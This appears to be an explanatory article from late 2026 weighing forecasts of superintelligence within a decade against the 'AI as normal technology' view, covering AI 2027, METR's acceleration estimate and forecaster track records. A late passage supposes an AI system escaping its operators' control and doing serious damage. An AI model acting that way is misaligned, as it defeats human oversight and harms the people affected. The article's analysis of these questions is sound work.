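# Arguments that superintelligent AI within a decade is overforecast, and the view of AI as a normal technology

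## What the forecasts say and what critics dispute

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. No such system exists yet. The strongest systems of late 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data. Companies increasingly run these models as AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents write software and prove theorems, and at the leading AI companies they do a growing share of the research for the next generation of models.

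Many AI researchers and company leaders expect AI to surpass the best human experts within a few years, and some expect it to endanger humanity. Critics reply that these forecasts are too confident, too early, or both. An event is overforecast when forecasters assign it a higher probability than the evidence supports. A critic who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by some date disagrees sharply with a forecaster who gives it 60%, even though both think it is possible.

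### Three claims

Discussions of superintelligence usually combine several predictions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes three that together make up the superintelligence view.

Imminent self-improvement is the claim that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that progress will then speed up dramatically. The mechanism is called recursive self-improvement, because each better AI is also better at the research that produces the next one. A company can also run many copies of one model, so the number of AI researchers matters as well as their skill. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, describes a white paper by a group that includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. The group estimates that once models do research at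 expert level, a single developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of its scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. Such a runaway is usually called an intelligence explosion, and the group considers it far from certain.

Imminent superintelligence is the claim that this process will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at nearly every kind of mental work. Imminent transformation is the claim that superintelligence would change how people live very shortly after it arrives, perhaps by producing a century of technological progress in ten years. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people lived.

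A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next, and the probability that all of them are true falls with each uncertain claim. Someone who gives 70% to self-improvement, 70% to superintelligence if self-improvement happens, and 70% to rapid transformation if both happen gives only about 34% to all three. But AI might also reach superintelligence more slowly, through ordinary research and larger computers, so an argument against runaway self-improvement does not by itself rule out superintelligence by 2036. Williams adds that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, and thinks the best sceptical arguments attack only the speed and scale.

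### The forecasts in late 2026

The best-known statement of the superintelligence view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, and describes, with dates for each step, how such AI might arrive. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Readers often took the title for a firm date.

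In November 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts to much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which covers two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the group's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

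The largest cause of the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

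The estimate is important to the debate, but outsiders can hardly check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Accounts of the headline number also differ in scope. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives a narrower version, in which the doubling applies to progress on well-scoped tasks. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether progress on well-scoped tasks indicates progress in general.

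From this and other data Lifland and colleagues made several rough projections of when the superhuman researcher arrives:

| Method | Projected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of models' "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity along an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
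| Extend the growing productivity gain from each extra point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share inputs. Two of them use self-reports of how much AI helps, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. Davidson's model assumes something that a leading critic doubts. Even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026, so either the model was badly off in August or METR's estimate is too high. The group mostly thinks the model was off and is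 still looking for the reason. However, several of the projections leave out any further acceleration from automation, and including it would make the dates earlier.

Patel's own forecast moved almost as far. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November Patel expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of the evidence came from AI companies, including Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. The rest came from mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving famous open problems in 2026. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and knack for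 connecting known ideas as mathematics.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply to readers, Patel (2026) still rejected the idea that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and repeated an older argument that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. But Patel's estimate of AI research in particular had changed. If AI can automate that one job, the missing abilities may follow.

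Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that yields AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20% in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mostly about what people in the field call a software-only singularity, in which better AI uses a company's fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed supply of data more efficiently, and so produces better AI again. Kokotajlo thinks that loop will probably run a long way before it fizzles out, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence.

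Erdil expects significant advances over the next few years, including, in 2027, AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men said that even the lower probability is high enough for civilisation to need a plan.

Wider surveys give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reports an April and May 2026 poll of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of good predictions. The poll asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as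 much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Multiplying those figures puts the typical expert's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%, though the medians may come from different people. LEAP's definition of AGI requires less skill than the one Lifland and colleagues used when they gave 35 to 65% before 2028, although its cost condition makes it stricter in one respect. Wording alone doesn't explain so wide a gap. The poll predates the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and anyone citing it as the view of experts in December 2026 should say so. Still, it shows that the short forecasts were a minority position among specialists as recently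 as May.

### Objections of different strength

"Superintelligence within a decade" means superintelligence by the end of 2036. Arguments against this forecast often fail to distinguish three objections that need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest objection is that superintelligence will not arrive by the end of 2028. To defend it, a critic needs only some source of delay, such as a shortage of computing power or training runs that take months however clever the researchers are. Ruling out superintelligence by 2036 is much harder, because ten years leave room for several generations of models and for new methods, and a delay that makes a 2027 forecast wrong may last only three or four years. A critic has to argue that the obstacles are lasting or that progress will slow for a long time.

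The strongest objection, which applies whatever the forecast date, is that "superintelligence" is not a coherent prediction, because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more and more of. A system can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for a century and still mishandle an errand, so there may never be a day when it passes "the best humans" at everything. This objection has some force against the phrase "far more capable", which has no scale attached, but less against the forecasts above. LEAP named a percentile, a share of tasks and a price, and Lifland and colleagues describe a choice that a company would make between two teams of researchers. These definitions are imprecise at the edges, but it is fairly easy to imagine what would meet them.

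A critic can hold one of these objections without holding the others. In early 2026, Patel expected superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade", a view that rejects 2028 but could still treat 2035 as quite likely. Patel also didn't think the idea was meaningless. LEAP's median expert doubts 2036 too, yet gives high odds to AGI before the end of the century. Erdil is somewhere between the two, with a median of 2040 for full automation, which makes it less likely than not by 2036 but leaves a good deal of probability before then. A critic may also find the word "superintelligence" confused, whatever the date, and still expect machines to outdo every human AI researcher by 2028.

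A slow year for AI would therefore support the objection to 2028 but provide little evidence about 2036. Patel's change of mind is evidence against the claim that nothing will happen before the mid-2030s, but it has no bearing on the argument about coherence.

### The critics and what they accept

The critics cited most often below come from several fields. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" and expect people and institutions to set the pace of its effects. Erdil doubts the feedback loop. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker has long objected to treating intelligence as a single all-purpose power. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in early 2025 that AI's take-off would be relatively slow, and the economist Robin Hanson has questioned which fears about AI are reasonable. Williams counts Narayanan, Erdil, Pinker, Cowen, Hanson and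 the AI policy researcher Séb Krier among the "responsible" sceptics.

Williams calls these sceptics "responsible" because they face up to how fast AI is improving. They do not call today's models fancy auto-complete, claim that the current method is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities rest on something a machine could never reproduce. They therefore don't need to explain away results such as the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, by a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude.

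In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to be building tests for it. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check reliably, and on open-ended ones, such as deciding what research is worth doing. Their second claim, which does not depend on the first, is that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed more than the speed of AI progress will.

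The computer scientist Cal Newport concedes less. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI, which is a much stronger claim than doubting a date. It is also riskier than Erdil's position. Erdil can keep the same median forecast even if AI solves one hard problem after another, as long as the loop does not close. Newport has to identify something that these companies' systems will never be able to do, and the results of 2026 have made that harder.

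## What it means to call AI a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal technology view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology in their sense can transform the world. They object to treating AI as something like a new species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent, which they say both optimists and pessimists tend to do.

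### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to make three claims. They describe present AI as a tool rather than a humanlike intelligence. They predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades, and that people will stay in control, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of human work. They also argue that people can and should keep control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

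Some of these claims could be right even if others are wrong. The description might be accurate in 2026 and false in 2030. The prediction might fail while much of the advice stayed good, since a hospital benefits from better computer security whether AI transforms medicine in five years or in thirty. Narayanan summarizes the prediction about work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

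All three claims rest on rejecting technological determinism, the idea that a technology's properties determine its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor think those effects emerge from how people, companies and governments use the technology, so nobody can predict them from the engineering alone. They give the example of chatbots, where most observers did not foresee the spread of AI companions or the "AI psychosis" associated with chatbots that flatter their users. The election manipulation that many people did expect has not materialised. This argument also limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can predict. The history of earlier technologies gives them some basis for forecasting the pace of AI's effects, but much less for forecasting what the effects will be.

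"AI as Normal Technology" presents its forecast as the median outcome, roughly the middle of what its authors consider plausible, and attaches no probabilities to it. A reader could accept that median and still want precautions against something much faster. The forecast covers a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, but about what comes afterwards the paper says, "We do not know." It compares this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The comparison works if the period the forecast covers lasts for decades. If AI compresses that period into a few years, the world will soon move beyond what the forecast covers. The paper justifies stopping there partly by rejecting any such fast take-off.

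### Three misreadings

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment, and interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published that September, explains that a weak model is therefore no evidence for their view, and that a breakthrough announced the next day should not count against it. The two read GPT-5 as a sign that companies were shifting their effort from better models to better products. GPT-5 selected a model automatically, which mattered because hardly any ChatGPT users had been using the slower "thinking" models.

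By that rule, the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute the normal technology view. But the 2025 essay also argues that progress in AI methods has its own speed limits. The rule does not cover that argument, and breakthroughs are relevant to it.

The guide also gives a much shorter version of the thesis. In this version, a long chain of causes connects an advance in AI capability to its effect on society, and AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, which gives people and institutions many chances to shape the result. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who accepts this account already subscribes to the thesis. They call it a very weak claim and concede that many readers find it almost tautological. They think it worth stating because it conflicts with the superintelligence view, and because two contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold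 them.

However, a forecaster such as Kokotajlo can agree that AI changes nothing until it is deployed, yet expect AI to do much of the deploying itself, and quickly. The claim that AI's effects will take decades therefore needs separate evidence. Development and deployment are also hard to separate inside an AI company. When Anthropic lets Claude lead part of its research, the model is already helping to develop its successor, and no outside customer has had to adopt anything.

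Critics have mostly attacked the stronger claims. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six theses it finds in the essay. Four concern AI itself: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can control AI safely without aligning it (giving it aims that match what people intend). The other two concern policy and would let governments give low priority to risks that are speculative or not yet immediate. None of the six follows from the weak claim. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the reply, by Scott Alexander, mostly talked past them. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement, and they do not.

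They also see little middle ground between their view and the "AI 2027" scenario, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society and a mixture may contradict itself. If they are wrong, they say, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". Yet elsewhere in the guide they say that their economic arguments and safety arguments overlap very little, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other.

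Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the writer Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. That is a middle position in the ordinary sense. The claim that there is no middle ground is more convincing when it concerns only speed, because nobody can consistently expect AI to quickly remove the obstacles to its own adoption and also expect those obstacles to last for decades.

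### The position in November 2026

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor founded a non-profit research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Kapoor and colleagues define its worldview by four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- Human and organisational change, more than AI progress, will set the pace of social transformation.
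- Institutions, the established ways of organising knowledge, work and government, provide stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform.
- Managing AI's risks takes a broad set of defences. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, the most neglected, must become central.

They also place themselves on a two-by-two chart, with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously people take the bottlenecks between capability and effect.

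| | Takes bottlenecks less seriously | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinism: superintelligence will sweep the bottlenecks away | STABL |
| **Takes AI's potential less seriously** | No view described | Defence of the status quo: technology must fit existing organisations and professions |

Kapoor and colleagues classify many heads of AI companies as determinists, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they also expect it to overpower everything else. In medicine, for example, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A defender of the status quo replies that clinical trials take years, and often stops there. In STABL, the next question is whether drug testing could become faster, for example by running some of it in computer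 simulations.

The chart is useful for showing that concern about bottlenecks can lead to reform as well as to resistance. But it is less neutral than it looks, because both axes measure whether people take something "seriously", and few people would place themselves low on either. For example, a determinist may have thought hard about clinical trials and concluded that AI will shorten them.

The position's central causal claim has not changed since 2025, but some of the claims around it have. The four theses do not mention decades or repeat the claim that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. These omissions are not retractions, because a short list signed by three founders need not include everything that two of them believe.

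The treatment of self-improvement has changed more. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they seldom discussed it because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the technology, and because they thought the field was nowhere close to it. STABL lists measuring progress towards self-improvement as the first of four research directions.

STABL's call for "dramatic institutional change" can be reconciled with the earlier claim that AI requires no drastic intervention. The interventions that Narayanan and Kapoor opposed were mainly restrictions on who may build or release AI, and they had already written in 2025 that existing laws and institutions would need enormous changes before AI could deliver its economic benefits. On balance, the emphasis has changed more than the thesis. Self-improvement is the exception, because it would make little sense to put it first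 on a research agenda if it could not affect the conclusion.

### Nuclear weapons, automated research and unsupervised agents

The concept is easy to apply to electricity but harder to apply to nuclear weapons, which changed world politics without spreading through the economy. The bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Kapoor and Narayanan call such weapons "abnormal", in quotation marks, although they had earlier denied that they were sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

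Their distinction is mainly about policy. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the ordinary process of government. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military force. Those efforts were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The basic techniques are well known, and rivals can match the leading models within months, so restrictions on AI would have to keep growing to have any effect.

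This is a good argument about which policies can work, but it does not show that AI is safe. A technology as dangerous as a nuclear weapon and much harder to contain would be abnormal and even more of a threat. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The slow spread that makes AI look normal in the economy therefore gives no protection against deliberate misuse, for which they rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

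A technology that does research is another hard case. Power stations offer no precedent for it, but computers offer a partial one, since they have long helped engineers design new computers. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, new products would still be developed and adopted at human speed. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about the limits on methods, in which case self-improvement might have some sudden effects.

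In a footnote to the guide, they go further and write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. That fits awkwardly with the main text, where they write that the thesis holds even if AI improves itself. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration does not show that AI can sustain self-improvement alone, but "nowhere close" is harder to defend than it was in September 2025.

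AI is hardest to describe as a tool when agents work for days without supervision. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, criticised the report in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the prompt nor the code. Still, they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck and with little or no human help.

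Narayanan and Kapoor can still call such a system a tool, because they separate what a system is able to do from the power that people give it. People have more control over an agent confined to a test computer than over the same agent with access to a company's bank account. On this account, a system remains a tool only as long as people keep limiting its power, and companies under pressure may stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to prevent that.

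*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines how much change the word "normal" can cover. It cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The executives would keep the formal authority to refuse, but if refusing became rare and hard to justify, it would be unclear how much control humans still had.

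### Slow effects and continuity with the past

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens finds a faulty inference in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. On the blogger's reading, they argue that AI's effects arrive gradually, infer that AI is continuous with past technologies, and conclude that it is therefore normal. The first step does not support the second, because a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from everything before it.

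The blogger argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting a technology, but little evidence about the technology itself. Farming is a good example, though not one the blogger uses. It took thousands of years to spread, yet it changed human life more deeply than most inventions that spread in a decade. Earlier technologies gave human minds better ways to act on the world, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself, so the history of electricity may be the wrong reference class (the set of past cases used to judge a new one). The blogger adds that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those already seen.

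Narayanan and Kapoor assume that, despite obvious differences, AI is similar enough to past technologies that established patterns of adoption should apply unless specific evidence points the other way. This is not quite the inference that the blogger attributes to them. It avoids the logical error, but they still have to defend the assumption.

The objection weakens the description of AI as a normal technology more than it weakens the advice. The advice depends mostly on governments and companies having time to respond, and they will have that time if effects arrive slowly, whether or not AI is comparable to electricity. But a slow pace doesn't limit how far the changes eventually go. The two sides may disagree less about this than their titles suggest. The blogger thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035,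 and Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict what will follow the world they describe.

### The trouble with the label

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay, but many people hear "normal" as "ordinary". Chris Freeland, introducing their work at an Internet Archive book talk, described their vision as "plain old, boring, normal" technology and compared everyday AI to "a word processor on steroids". In the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but say it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They also left out the "a" before "normal technology" because they mean a way of treating AI in general, rather than assigning one product to a category.

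The legal scholar Paul Ohm (2026), reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the journal Jotwell in *The New "Normal"*, thinks the confusion caused by the word "normal" is useful. People ask how anyone could call generative AI normal, and then learn that the comparison is with electricity and the internet. Ohm also likes that the label is broad enough that people who disagree about much else can accept it. He accepts it himself, although he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and give too little attention to the concentration of power in a few companies.

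Ohm values the phrase most for placing the burden of proof on those who expect the coming decades to be unlike any other period in the history of technology. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence from people who predict something unprecedented. But whether AI resembles electricity is the point in dispute, and calling AI normal doesn't settle it. Enough evidence should also overturn the presumption that AI is normal, and the label doesn't specify how much that would be.

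A related weakness is that the phrase "normal technology" covers both modest and much stronger claims. A reader who accepts the modest claim that AI must be deployed before it affects anyone may also come to believe that the effects will take decades and that control is not particularly hard, because all three claims share the same label.

### What would refute the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They have also ruled out a good deal of evidence by saying that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should count. When the "AI 2027" group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices could still lead to radically different futures, including the one in "AI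 2027". Probably no realistic observation would refute the weak causal claim, but the stronger predictions are easier to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, and deny only that sudden economic effects would follow. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents, proposes a test that doesn't address this economic claim. It predicts that agents will improve sharply once the environments they work in pass a certain threshold of reliable checking, and it treats the normal technology view as a rival theory that predicts smooth improvement. A smooth curve in the data would refute the paper's prediction, but a sharp jump in what agents can do would still be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

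Economic growth is a better measure. *AGI is not a milestone* accepts that a qualitative change in the growth rate would be a good sign that the economy had fundamentally changed. It notes that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, and that some people hope for 10% from AI. Several years of growth near 10%, driven by AI across many industries, would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects will take decades. In May 2026 the evidence still favoured that view. Thompson found that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

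National growth figures are slow to reflect AI's effects, however, and growth may be slow either because AI can't yet do the work well enough or because other obstacles hold it back. Only the second explanation would support the normal technology view. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe plans to detect when agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. They accept that this would test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. If agents could reliably do most of the work in an industry and it still took many years to change, the barriers would be real. If the industry changed within a year or two, the earlier delay would have been mostly due to a lack of capable AI rather than institutional resistance. Software is the natural place to look first because agents are already strong there.

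The 2025 essay also makes a narrower prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If this proved wrong, it would weaken the argument that superintelligence is incoherent, but would not show that adoption is fast. The claim that control is not particularly hard needs a separate test. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and did serious damage even though they had followed ordinary good practice, that would count heavily against the claim, even if the economy hardly changed that year.

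## How well forecasters and sceptics have done

People who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest change in human history within the next few years. Changes like that almost never happen, so a sceptic can call the prediction improbable before looking at any test results. Williams lists this among the general reasons for doubt and ties it to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

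### How a low prior works

A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before seeing the specific evidence for it. How far the evidence should move that probability depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

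Suppose one person gives superintelligence by some date a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if superintelligence is coming by that date as if it isn't. The first person's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%, and the second person's rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. Neither has made a mistake, but only the second now thinks superintelligence is more likely than not.

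More evidence would narrow the gap. Another result of the same strength would take the two estimates to about 50% and 92%. But the ratios can only be multiplied like this if the results are independent, and much of the evidence about AI is not. Scores in mathematics, coding and research tend to rise together because the same model improvements raise them all, so ten rising scores may be only slightly stronger evidence than two or three.

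### Which past cases to count

A forecaster's prior usually depends on the reference class. Farming and industry are perhaps the only changes in the last 12,000 years as large as the one superintelligent AI would bring. Two such changes in 1,200 decades gives a prior of under 0.2% that another will begin in any given decade. A forecaster who counts major new technologies instead has dozens of cases, most of which took decades to change daily life.

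A defender of the superintelligence view can reply that a new and more capable kind of mind should be compared instead with the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species. That comparison suggests very large effects. But it relies on about one case, which unfolded over many thousands of years, so it gives almost no guidance about dates.

Kokotajlo accepts the Bayesian rule but thinks people often misjudge what is improbable. In an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he criticised economists who rule out growth above 10% a year as unprecedented. He argued that growth used to be far slower than it is now, so anyone applying the same rule two hundred years ago would have ruled out the growth that followed. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that no Industrial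 Revolution was about to happen.

Both are right. Predicting that no revolution will happen is nearly always correct, but it fails on the occasions that matter most. Kokotajlo says forecasters must choose which trend to extend, and that applies to his own forecast too. World economic growth has not sped up since about the 1960s, so the rising curve he describes appears only if the data start centuries earlier.

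The argument from priors is therefore a good reason to start with a low estimate and to lower it further for each speculative step, which Kokotajlo also accepts. It doesn't justify keeping the estimate low regardless of later evidence. A sceptic who still gives 1% after the results of 2026 has to argue that those results are weak evidence, and could look for support in the record of past forecasts.

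### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups had given low probabilities to what actually happened:

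| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (reached in July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

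By the rule above, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a ratio of 3.7. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but that overstates the case because the faster-than-expected improvement in language models affected every row. The experts did not forecast the Olympiad result well either, giving a gold medal by 2025 about a one-in-twelve chance.

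The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about green technology, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general rule that technology arrives sooner, or later, than people expect therefore cannot correct the AI forecasts.

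Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The two formulas give very different forecasts for AI, though both seem cautious, because one assumes no further progress and the other assumes that rapid improvement will continue.

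### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a plausible history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. In his story, programs that predict text become chatbots. Developers then get better answers by letting models write notes to themselves and by joining several models into "bureaucracies", which people now call teams of agents. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

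*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is an outside reader's check of the claims that "What 2026 Looks Like" made for 2022 to 2024. Of 35 claims, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share that were completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The reader spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The reader also scored each claim for difficulty, and every clear failure went beyond expert consensus at the time.

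Kokotajlo predicted some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted, and that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. New chip factories, however, took longer than he expected. He also expected agents to be trained on games, but they were trained on coding, mathematics and web research. He wrongly expected chatbot growth to slow in 2024.

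Kokotajlo's largest misses were about politics and culture. He predicted a flood of effective AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological territories, including a separate set of services for conservative Christians in America. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", although he thinks outsiders lack the data to be sure how much AI influences public debate.

Forecasters look better than they are when people single them out because their forecasts came true. Many people were making predictions about AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo says he got somewhat lucky with the exact years. But luck is a poor explanation for how he publicly predicted the whole sequence from text predictors to agents, in the right order and with roughly the right dates.

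### How the "AI 2027" dates moved

The "AI 2027" forecasters have changed their dates often, both to earlier and to later ones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of two of them up to January 2026. The table shows each one's median date for AGI, which they now equate with top-expert-dominating AI, though their earlier definitions varied. The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

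| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
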